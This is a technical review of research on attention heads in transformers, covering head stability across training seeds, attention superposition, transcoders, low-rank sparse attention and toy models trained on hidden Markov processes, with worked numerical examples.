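Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different model. If the structure of language determined each head's job, similar heads should appear in every model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 26 model designs. They trained 50 copies of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 copies of each design the size of GPT-2 small.

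Head 3 in one copy might correspond to head 7 in another, so Bali and colleagues compared heads by their attention patterns. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over 100 prompts. The highest similarity was the head's score for that pair of copies, and the average of these scores over all the other copies was its stability.

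In an 8-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers were consistently more stable than the middle ones, and the dip was greater in deeper models and on longer prompts. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than stable heads in the same layer. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small, made heads substantially more stable.

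A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a head's function returns. Attention weights are never negative, and many heads put most of their weight on the same default token, which makes unrelated heads look alike. For example, two heads with weights of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, although the first token is the only one that both attend to. The method also compares only where heads attend and ignores what information they move.

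Even so, the results limit what we can conclude from a circuit found in a single trained model. Much of the indirect-object circuit lies in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, and a separately trained copy might divide the same work differently among its heads. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. This would make sense if training tends to produce similar information in the residual stream as a whole, but the heads that contribute each part can vary.

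It is hard to go further with natural language because nobody has a list of the functions a language model should contain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head that looks uninterpretable may have several functions or may be one part of a function spread across heads. Attention maps alone may not distinguish the two cases, since a regular pattern may appear only after the outputs of several heads are added.

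## Breaking attention layers into units smaller than heads

In GPT-2 small, many heads perform several functions, and some functions are spread across more than one head, so the head may be the wrong unit for describing attention. Researchers have therefore looked for attention units, the smallest pieces of attention computation that can be understood on their own. A unit may be part of a head or a combination of several heads.

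Much of this work starts from the hypothesis of attention superposition, in which a layer performs more functions than it has heads, so each function is spread over several heads and each head serves several functions. If so, studying heads one at a time will not cleanly separate the layer's functions.

### Toy models of attention superposition

The idea extends an earlier finding that a small network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed that something similar happens with attention heads. For example, a single head cannot follow both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" without also raising the score of "keep ... in bay". The researchers trained one-layer models on artificial rules of this kind. When the data contained more incompatible rules than the model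 had heads, each rule spread over at least two heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how two heads can follow many such rules without error. In the "keep" example, the algorithm works as follows.

1. One head always attends to the current word. At "in" it raises the score of "mind", and at "at" it raises the score of "bay", whether or not "keep" has appeared.
2. The other head attends to "keep" if it has appeared, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current word and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

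The two outputs cancel unless "keep" is in the text. Someone who studied the second head alone would see it lowering the scores of "mind" and "bay" and could easily misread its purpose. But after working out the algorithm, the researchers said they "no longer feel certain" that it was superposition. Two heads with complementary jobs are enough to explain it, although the jobs were not so neatly divided between heads in the models they trained.

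The same doubt came up over *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post's task, the right answer depends on a pair of earlier tokens. Each of two heads attends to one token of the pair and raises the scores of several answers compatible with it, and only the right answer gets a boost from both. A commenter objected that spreading an algorithm over heads is not enough to make it superposition, and one of the post's authors came to mostly agree. A single head with four or more dimensions can also solve the task, so the algorithm did not have to be spread over two heads.

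A third toy model avoids some of this ambiguity because its designers chose the functions in advance. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly created five attention units, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. The correct output was the combined output of all five, with negative numbers set to zero (ReLU). They trained a model to produce the same output with only two heads. The model learned how much of each unit to put into each head, and it used the same proportions for the attention patterns and the OV circuits.

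A little algebra shows how this can work. Let $m_k$ be the pair of numbers that gives unit $k$'s share in each head. If $X$ is the residual stream, $A_k$ the unit's attention pattern and $M_k$ its OV circuit, then the output of the two heads before the ReLU is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_k m_{k,h}A_k\Big)X\Big(\sum_l m_{l,h}M_l\Big)=\sum_{k,l}(m_k\cdot m_l)\,A_kXM_l$$

The correct output contains only the terms where $k = l$. Every other term is interference, in which the model uses one unit's attention pattern to move another unit's information.

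Interference between two units can cancel even if both units use both heads. Suppose unit 1 has shares (0.71, 0.71) in the two heads and unit 2 has shares (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1's pattern then moves unit 2's information with a strength of 0.5 in the first head and −0.5 in the second, which sum to zero. It moves unit 1's own information with a strength of 0.5 in each head, which adds up to the full strength of 1.

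Five units cannot all cancel in this way, because only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. If the five pairs of shares were spaced evenly around a circle, each unit would interfere with two others at a strength of 0.31 and with the other two at −0.81. This interference does little harm if the units are sparse, because most units have no attention between most pairs of positions, and a sparse OV circuit affects only a few numbers in the output. The ReLU also removes negative errors wherever the correct output is zero. When the OV circuits were dense, the researchers tended not to see superposition.

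The model shows that superposition can be useful, but superposition is easier for it than for a transformer. The model is given the five attention patterns and can subtract one from another, whereas a real head must compute its own pattern through a softmax, which never gives a negative weight.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody chooses the functions of a language model in advance, so researchers need a method that can recover more functions than there are heads. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Kissane and colleagues used to inspect GPT-2 small. For an activation $a$, its two steps are:

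$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e), \qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

The encoder, $W_e$, calculates how active each feature is. The decoder, $W_d$, holds one direction for each feature and adds them up to approximate the original activation. Training reduces the squared error between $a$ and $\hat a$, and a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most features at zero. Researchers compare designs by the error and by the average number of active features, known as L0. Having more active features makes it easier to reduce the error, so a fair comparison holds either L0 or the error fixed.

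A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, so its features describe the information at one point in the model. A transcoder has a similar structure but predicts the activations at a later point, so its features substitute for the computation in between. A transcoder for an attention layer also has to move information between positions, which requires attention patterns.

### Multi-token transcoders

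Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first tried to train a replacement layer with many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the layer was hard to train. *Progress on Attention* (2025) describes their simpler method, multi-token transcoders, which take their attention patterns from the original heads. Each transcoder has 100,000 features and imitates a single layer of an 18-layer transformer.

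1. At every source position $j$, an encoder calculates the activation $a_{j,f}$ of each feature $f$ from the residual stream.
2. Each feature has a head-loading vector, which contains one number $\ell_{f,h}$ for each original head $h$. The transcoder uses these numbers to mix the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, and this pattern moves the activation to the destination.
3. At the destination position $i$, a decoder multiplies the activation that arrives by the feature's output direction $d_f$.

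The prediction for the destination, leaving out constant terms, is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_f\Big(\sum_j\sum_h \ell_{f,h}A^h_{ij}\,a_{j,f}\Big)d_f$$

For example, suppose a feature has loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two heads, whose attention weights from $i$ to $j$ are 0.5 and 0.8. The feature's attention weight is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. If its activation at $j$ is 2, then 0.62 × 2 = 1.24 arrives at $i$.

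Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and several had almost identical loadings.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called these results a "moderate update" in favour of attention superposition.

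The result is evidence that mixtures of heads describe a layer more compactly than single heads do. But a feature that can mix patterns is also more flexible, so some of the advantage may not reflect how the layer works. For instance, such a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's to remove unneeded attention. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features with positive attention to the current token and negative attention to the previous one, which no single softmax head can produce.

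Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether where a head attends is coupled to what it moves. If the two were independent, features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns nothing about movement, should work just as well as the transcoder's when sent through attention heads. In one comparison, the transcoder's features looked only somewhat cleaner. In another, they trained an encoder purely as an autoencoder, then trained a decoder to move its features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the single-head transcoder. They gave better results when very few features were active and the error was high, but similar or much worse results elsewhere. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two parts are probably coupled, so a full description of an attention unit would have to include both.

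Functions may spread across layers as well as across heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both together. They chose these layers for having the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. This shows that the layers have a lot of structure in common. It is weaker evidence that they share a computation, because the joint autoencoder would also need fewer active features if both layers received the same information from the residual stream.

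Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. Their transcoders cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because they copy the original attention patterns. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to rebuild these patterns from simple pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not reduce the error. The researchers suspect that the pairs were too simple, because each matched only one direction in the query with one in the key.

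### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Lorsa, a method for training a replacement attention layer that learns its own attention patterns. The replacement layer has thousands of much smaller heads, called units here. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes along one direction. At each position, only the units with the largest activations contribute to the output. He and colleagues trained replacement layers for two open language models, using 800 million tokens per model.

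| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

The units are not fully independent, because 64 of them share each QK circuit in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. wanted to make the QK circuits one-dimensional too, but performance fell sharply when the circuits had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. This fits the trouble Jermyn et al. had with simple pairs of query and key features. For instance, an induction head has to match any word that might precede the current one, which may take many dimensions.

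Lorsa found smaller versions of several known heads, including induction heads, name movers and copy suppression heads. One unit in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you", after words that often precede it, such as "thank", "with" and "do". Its output corresponds almost equally to two original heads in the same layer, 5.0 and 5.7.

In Llama, He and colleagues examined the units active for "36+62=". At the equals sign, three units bring in information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other units bring in information about the second number. They respond to numbers ending in 2, numbers between 55 and 99, and numbers between 38 and 63, and only 62 fits all three. No unit stands for 36 or 62 by itself. Some of these units also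 behave differently with other operations. For example, one unit responds to second numbers ending in 2 when the model is adding, but to a second number of 2 or 12 when it is multiplying.

He and colleagues calculated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa unit in Pythia, then counted the fewest heads that together account for more than 90% of the unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more than three. By this count, about half of the units are spread over two or more heads. The main text of the paper instead gives about 25%, which matches the share that needs three or more. The count also depends on the cut-off, because a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head and 5% from another counts as spread over two.

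A function can also spread over heads without superposition. Both heads behind the "you" unit are induction heads, so they may both perform the same function. Superposition requires more functions than heads, with the heads jointly performing them. To distinguish superposition from duplication, researchers would have to show that each head also performs other functions and that the heads' unwanted effects cancel, as they do in the toy model.

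### Several computations inside one head

Lorsa and the multi-token transcoders train new components to imitate a layer. A more direct way to split a head is to decompose its own weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part of a head's OV circuit reads along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along another, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. A head with 64 dimensions has up to 64 parts.

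Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used these parts to look for several computations in one head. They gave each part a mask between 0 and 1 that set how much of it to keep. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while keeping as few parts as possible. In the OV circuits, they replaced whatever a mask removed with its counterpart from a run on a slightly different prompt, so that later layers still received normal-looking activations.

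On the indirect-object task and two others, a small set of directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely. Ahmad and colleagues report that the name mover heads contain several overlapping subfunctions along different directions. On a pronoun task, scaling the signal along single directions reliably moved the prediction towards "he" or "she", which is causal evidence that parts of a component can be adjusted separately. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the directions are still hard to interpret.

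The decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, whether or not the model uses them separately. If a head copies colour and shape with equal strength, the directions for colour and shape are a valid answer, but so is any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. Evidence that the directions mean something therefore has to come from outside the decomposition.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide some for the QK circuit. A head's score for a destination token $r$ and a source token $s$, before scaling and the softmax, is

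$$r^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s)$$

A term is large only if $r$ has a strong component along $u_k$ and $s$ has one along the matching $v_k$. If these directions correspond to features, the head works like a list of tests, each for one feature in the destination and its partner in the source.

Franco and colleagues first built a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained it to store the features accurately while one head learned to attend whenever a particular feature was in the destination token and another was in the source token. After training, the QK circuit had only one large singular value, whose directions lined up with the two features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, one head learned 20 such pairs, and each lined up with its own directions. The features the head used had also become perpendicular to the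 rest. So one head can hold many streams in separate subspaces, at least in a model where training penalises interference between features.

Real models do not come with a list of features, so Franco and colleagues tested this idea indirectly. If directions match features, a few terms should account for most of the head's preference for one token over the others. In heads from Pythia-160M's indirect-object circuit, one to four directions were typically enough, and this number fell during training. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the directions without changing the singular values. GPT-2 small gave similar results for most of the heads tested.

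This supports the idea that a head uses only a few of its directions for any one decision. The remaining directions could serve other functions, but this does not show that they do. Some heads in Pythia needed more directions than others. In the toy model, when a head had more features to track than dimensions, which is the situation attention superposition describes, some of the less important features began to share directions and so were less cleanly separated.

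### When sharpening one head makes the model worse

If heads share their functions, improving one head could disrupt how it works with the others. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. They trained the model on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters with their labels, followed by a third character that the model had to label. By the end of training, the heads in the second layer attended to the correct one of the two labels and copied it to the output.

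The heads looked alike when averaged over many sequences, but their attention could differ a lot on individual sequences. None attended perfectly, and average attention to the right label levelled off at about 0.8.

Singh and colleagues then sharpened the attention of single heads by lowering the temperature of the softmax, which means dividing the scores by a smaller number. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but halving the temperature turns the scores into 4 and 0 and the weights into 0.98 and 0.02. Sharpening a head improved performance when it was the only active head in the layer, but often made the model worse when all the heads were active.

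Heads that make different mistakes could produce this result. Suppose one head gives the right label a weight of 0.4 and the wrong label 0.6, while another gives them 0.65 and 0.35. The right label has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95. Halving the first head's temperature changes its weights to about 0.31 and 0.69, and the wrong label then has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.96.

The experiment shows that a head's best setting depends on the other heads. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store their many rules in superposition, since eight eight-dimensional heads have to handle 12,800 classes. They call this somewhat speculative, and the example above shows why, because it needs only two imperfect heads whose votes add up, without superposition.

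### Whether the model itself uses these units

Methods that train a replacement for a layer are designed to produce many small units, so finding many is not surprising. An induction head that can copy any of 1,000 words using 64 dimensions may be performing a single operation, "copy the word that came next last time". A Lorsa unit can write along only one direction, so it takes at least 64 units to cover everything the head writes. The limit on active units then favours a separate unit for each common word or type of word. Pythia's Lorsa units include separate ones for induction on "you", on "ve", on last names and on Italian text, but the same units would appear whether the model had many narrow induction functions or one broad one.

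Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for attention units by grouping transcoder features with similar head loadings. They expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large groups for general copying, but the sizes followed a smooth curve with no gap between the two kinds. Analyzing two layers together gave much the same result. There may therefore be no single correct size for an attention unit, and a method that fixes the size in advance will merge some functions or split others.

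Lorsa also failed to explain between 11.2% and 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output, depending on how He and colleagues set up the QK circuits. Starting with the original QK circuits and letting them change during training gave the best result, and keeping them fixed gave the worst. Lorsa's errors tended to occur on the same tokens as those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, and to point in similar directions. This suggests that the errors are not random noise and that both methods may miss the same structure.

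He and colleagues also report that most Lorsa units were inactive and that units sharing a QK circuit may not make sense independently. Their early attempts to find units that work together across layers, as the two heads of the induction mechanism do, failed. When they used GPT-4o to write explanations of Pythia's units and predict the units' behaviour from those explanations, Lorsa did better than sparse autoencoders in 6 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Lorsa units are thus about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features, but that does not mean they are the parts that the model uses.

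*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) makes the same point about sparse dictionary methods in general, including Lorsa. Their success shows that they are useful, but does not directly test superposition. A direct test would need some sign that a particular number of units is correct. In May 2023, Anthropic proposed using as such a sign the total information needed to write down both the dictionary and the activations. This total rises if there are too few features, because the activations become complicated, or too many, because the dictionary becomes long. On artificial data with a known number of features, the total was lowest at about the right number. Anthropic wrote that a similar minimum in real data would be significant evidence of "real features". It later looked for a comparable turning point in the error of dictionaries for small digit-recognition networks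 and found none, although many of the features were easy to interpret.

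## Models trained on data with known independent parts

Researchers can generate their own training data to have a correct answer to check against, which language lacks. If they build the data from five hidden processes, they know there are five streams to find and what each should contain. In the simplest cases, they can also calculate how much attention each earlier token should get. They can then test whether the streams occupy separate subspaces of the residual stream and, independently, whether they pass through separate heads.

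### The Mess3 process and its ideal attention weights

Much of this work uses Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, and emits a visible token at each step. At each step, Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays in the same state with probability $1-2x$. Each state emits one particular token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

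The tokens alone do not determine the state, so a model can at best compute a belief, which is a probability for each of the three states. These probabilities add up to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the model has no earlier information. Seeing the token that state 1 usually emits moves the belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The change is $u$ = (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). To see how much this token should still count some steps later, we need the matrix of transition probabilities:

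$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-2x & x & x\\ x & 1-2x & x\\ x & x & 1-2x\end{pmatrix}=(1-3x)\,I+xJ$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and every entry of $J$ is 1. The numbers in $u$ add up to zero, so multiplying $u$ by $J$ gives zero, and after $n$ steps

$$u\,T^n=(1-3x)^n\,u$$

Every step therefore multiplies the token's influence by $1-3x$. This number is an eigenvalue of $T$, which means that $T$ multiplies certain vectors by it. If $x$ is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and without new information the belief one step later is (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).

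An ideal observer would update the whole belief after each token, using the previous belief as the starting point. A single attention layer cannot do this, because it processes all positions in parallel and what a head copies from a position can depend only on the contents of that position. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, describes the best available substitute as a sum of contributions from individual earlier positions. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating. For Mess3 it comes to

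$$b_i=\pi+\sum_{j\le i}(1-3x)^{\,i-j}\,u_{z_j}$$

where $\pi$ is the belief with no information and $u_{z_j}$ is the change that token $z_j$ would cause by itself. The sum has the same form as the update from an attention head, with the power of the eigenvalue as the attention weight and $u_{z_j}$ as the value vector. This gives an exact prediction: the weights should depend only on distance, and the direction of the value vectors only on the token.

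### Why some processes need two heads

With $x$ = 0.15, the ideal weights for tokens one, two and three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. These already add up to 1.02, and softmax weights cannot total more than one. But a head can use weights in the same proportions, such as 0.28, 0.15 and 0.08, and make its value vectors twice as long.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this process, with $\alpha$ = 0.6. The attention weights decayed at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. The theory also predicted their lengths. The second position put an unusually large weight on the first, and the value vector at the first position was correspondingly shorter. The results differed from the theory mainly in the size of the first two embedding vectors.

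The pattern of points in the residual stream after the attention layer matched the constrained equation closely for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The feedforward block then transformed this pattern into one that closely resembled the ideal observer's beliefs. In the published version, Piotrowski and colleagues also studied deeper models, in which later layers refine the beliefs.

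With $x$ = 0.45, the process leaves its current state in nine steps out of ten. Evidence for a state is therefore evidence against the same state one step later, and weak evidence for it two steps later. The eigenvalue is −0.35, so the ideal weights are −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. A single head cannot produce these weights, because attention weights cannot be negative and the head copies the same value vector from a position to every destination. For such processes, Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head models captured only part of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem. The table shows what their theory predicts each head does in this example, again ignoring overall scale.

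| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight | −0.35 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Head A, which writes $u$ | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Head B, which writes $-u$ | 0.35 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

In the trained models, the two heads wrote in opposite directions, and their combined output alternated in sign as predicted. The models therefore used two heads to carry one stream, the belief about a single hidden state. This is not attention superposition, because the two heads perform only one function. But head B, like the second head in the "keep" example, would be easy to misread if studied alone.

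### Five hidden processes in one sequence

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes at once: three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. A Bloch Walk is a more general kind of process that emits one of four symbols and also has a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the researchers encoded the combination as one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model received only the token's number, such as 347, with no sign that it stood for five symbols.

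A model could represent its beliefs about these processes jointly or in factored form. A joint representation assigns a probability to every combination of states. There are $3^5$ = 243 combinations, and since the probabilities add up to one, 242 numbers are enough. A factored representation holds a separate belief about each process, which takes two numbers per process, or 10 in all. If the processes are independent, the factored version loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. For example, if one process has a 0.6 chance of being in its first state and another has a 0.5 chance, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

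The main experiments used a model with four layers and a residual stream 120 numbers wide. About 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream before training, and 11 did after training. A joint representation would have needed 135, more than the model's width, so the model could not have used one in full. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained models with a width of 480, more than enough for a joint representation, and found that these also learned the factored one. Linear regression on the residual stream accurately recovered the beliefs about all five processes.

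To test whether the five beliefs occupied separate subspaces, the researchers varied the symbols from each process in turn, holding the other four sequences fixed, and recorded which directions in the residual stream changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces were largely but not completely separate. Overlap fell during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two main directions for each process, which are the ones it needs according to the theory.

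The model had already learned to separate the five symbols in its token embeddings, before the first layer, so these subspaces did not come from the attention heads. The embedding matrix had about 12 substantial dimensions, as expected, because three of the symbols have three possible values and need two dimensions each, and the other two have four possible values and need three each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12). Recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, also learned representations that looked more factored than joint, although the factored pattern became less clean as the networks got wider. Learning to predict the data therefore seems to be enough to separate the streams, with or without attention heads.

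### Processes that are not independent

Shai and colleagues also linked the five processes in a chain, so that each depended on the symbols produced by those before it. The models still learned factored representations, as the theory predicts, because the tokens reveal all the symbols. Once an observer knows the symbols, learning more about one process's hidden state gives no further information about another's.

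The researchers then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Suppose two processes each have two equally likely states, and a token normally reveals both, but half the time a random token takes its place. If the token indicates state 1 for both processes, the correct probability that both are in state 1 is 0.625. Each process has a 0.75 chance of being in state 1, so a model with only separate beliefs would calculate 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, because separate beliefs can't represent that the token is either right about both processes or uninformative about both.

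When 20% of tokens were random, the models kept a nearly factored representation throughout training, even though this representation made their predictions slightly worse. With more noise, their representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then later used more dimensions to represent how the processes were related.

Shai and colleagues see this as evidence that transformers are biased towards factored representations, but the order of learning might have a simpler explanation. In the example, separate beliefs raise the probability of the right combination from 0.25 to 0.56, and a joint belief adds only another 0.06. A model that learns the most useful things first would therefore learn the factored representation before the joint one. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives some support to this explanation, since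 transformers in its toy task learned several attention patterns in stages, in order of statistical importance. Either way, a factored representation at one point in training does not guarantee that the data have independent parts.

### Whether separate streams use separate heads

Before running the experiments, Simplex published predictions for a model trained on two independent Mess3 processes at once. It predicted that the eigenvalues of the two processes would determine how many heads the model uses.

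| Eigenvalues | Predicted heads | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | the same weights suit both processes |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | the weights decay at different rates |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | one head for 0.7 and two for the alternating signs |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | one head can serve both processes at even distances, and the other covers odd distances |

When the eigenvalues are equal, a single head can handle both processes without mixing them up. If both are 0.7, for example, the head attends to a token two steps back with a weight proportional to 0.49, which is right for both processes, and its OV circuit writes the two updates into different subspaces. If the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, the ideal weights two steps back are proportional to 0.49 and 0.09, so no single weight can be right for both.

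The last prediction uses an eigenvalue of −0.7, which is impossible in Mess3 because $x$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the eigenvalue cannot go below −0.5. The same reasoning would work with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5.

The prediction of three heads is also uncertain because it assumes that each head will supply weights that one process can use directly. Only the combined output of the heads has to be correct, so two heads could be enough for eigenvalues of 0.7 and −0.3. Head A would write the update for process 1 and the negative of the update for process 2, while head B would write only the update for process 2.

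| Steps back | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A's weight | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.343 |
| Head B's weight | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.316 |
| Total for process 1 (A) | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.343 |
| Total for process 2 (B − A) | −0.300 | 0.090 | −0.027 |

Both totals are exactly right, and neither head needs a negative weight, but head A contributes to both processes, and process 2 depends on both heads. Head B's attention peaks two steps back, a pattern that fits neither process. Removing head A would disrupt both processes, although their updates never mix in the residual stream.

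*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* makes this argument in general and tests it on transformers trained on independent processes. It reports that a head in such a model may specialise in one process, work with other heads on one process, or contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the eigenvalues of the processes, the number of heads available and the course of training. Simplex was therefore right to expect the eigenvalues to matter, but they do not alone determine how the heads divide the work. Two processes with different eigenvalues can still share heads, even if the model represents them in orthogonal subspaces.

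To find the hidden regularity, the paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into the subspace for one process. In the example above, the same idea gives

$$E^{p}_{ij}=\sum_h g_{h,p}\,A^{h}_{ij}$$

where $g_{h,p}$ is the signed amount that head $h$ writes for process $p$. For process 2, $g$ is −1 for head A and 1 for head B, which gives the alternating weights in the last row of the table. According to the paper, the combined quantity can match the theory precisely even when no single attention map makes sense.

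This is the clearest evidence that separate subspaces and separate heads are different things, because the researchers know what each stream contains and how the model should update it. It also shows why an uninterpretable head is weak evidence that a model's computation is messy. But the measure depends on knowing which subspace belongs to which process, and in a language model, researchers would have to find the subspaces first.

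### How the number of heads changes specialisation

If heads can share work, adding more of them may change how a model divides it. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied this with a single attention layer. Each input contains pairs of a vector $x_l$ and a number $y_l$, related by a linear rule that changes between inputs. The model must predict the number for a new vector, $x_q$.

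With two or more heads, the model learned positive heads, which attend more to examples that resemble $x_q$ and add their numbers, and negative heads, which attend more to examples that differ from $x_q$ and subtract theirs. The learned scale of the attention scores, $\kappa$, is small, so with $L$ examples the softmax weights are approximately

$$p_l^{\pm}\approx\frac{1}{L}\Big(1\pm\kappa\,(x_l-\bar x)\cdot x_q\Big)$$

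where $\bar x$ is the average of the example vectors. Subtracting the negative head's weights from the positive head's removes the constant 1 and leaves a weight proportional to $(x_l-\bar x)\cdot x_q$, which can be positive or negative. For example, if two examples have similarities of 1 and −1 to $x_q$ and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the positive head's weights are 0.55 and 0.45 and the negative head's are 0.45 and 0.55. The difference is 0.10 and −0.10.

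The resulting prediction is close to what one step of gradient descent, a standard method of fitting a linear rule, would give, and its error is lower than a one-head model's. As in the Mess3 process with a negative eigenvalue, the model uses a pair of heads to get around the softmax's restriction to positive weights. Here, though, a single head can already make a usable prediction, and the second head makes it more accurate.

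He and colleagues then gave the model several regression tasks at once. When there were more heads than tasks, different heads served different tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many (five to seven tasks for four heads, for example), individual heads handled several tasks. The researchers call this sharing superposition. It involves more functions than heads, unlike the cases in which two heads share a single function. The result suggests that whether a head looks specialised depends partly on how many heads the designer provided.

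*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It compares small transformers that have different numbers of heads and were trained to multiply. The model with three heads had the clearest division of labour, with separate heads for three groups of subtasks, and adding more heads improved accuracy little. The evidence for this division comes from attention maps, which do not show what each head contributes to the answer.

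For some tasks, a single head is not enough, however wide it is. Tesfaye et al. (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, analysed a problem on directed graphs. Training reliably found one-head solutions when the graph had no cycles. When the graph had cycles, such as A → B → C → A, one-head models struggled to find the best solution available to them, whereas two-head models could solve the problem. This reason for having several heads differs from the capacity argument, which concerns interference between relations.

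How many heads a model needs also depends on what processes their output. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that one head can approximate almost any function if a neural network processes its output and the head is wide or precise enough. With only a linear classifier after it, one head cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The paper studies sets of tasks that are each easy for one head and a linear classifier, and proves limits on how well a few heads can support all of them together. A large feedforward block could therefore make up for having too few heads, and most of the toy models with exact results have a small feedforward block or none.

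Heads can also change roles during training. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, all the heads first learned the same pattern, the most important one, and some later switched to others. The mathematical analysis uses a simplified model, so it does not establish that heads in large language models go through the same stages. But it offers one reason why the course of training could affect which role each head ends up with.

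### How artificial data differ from language

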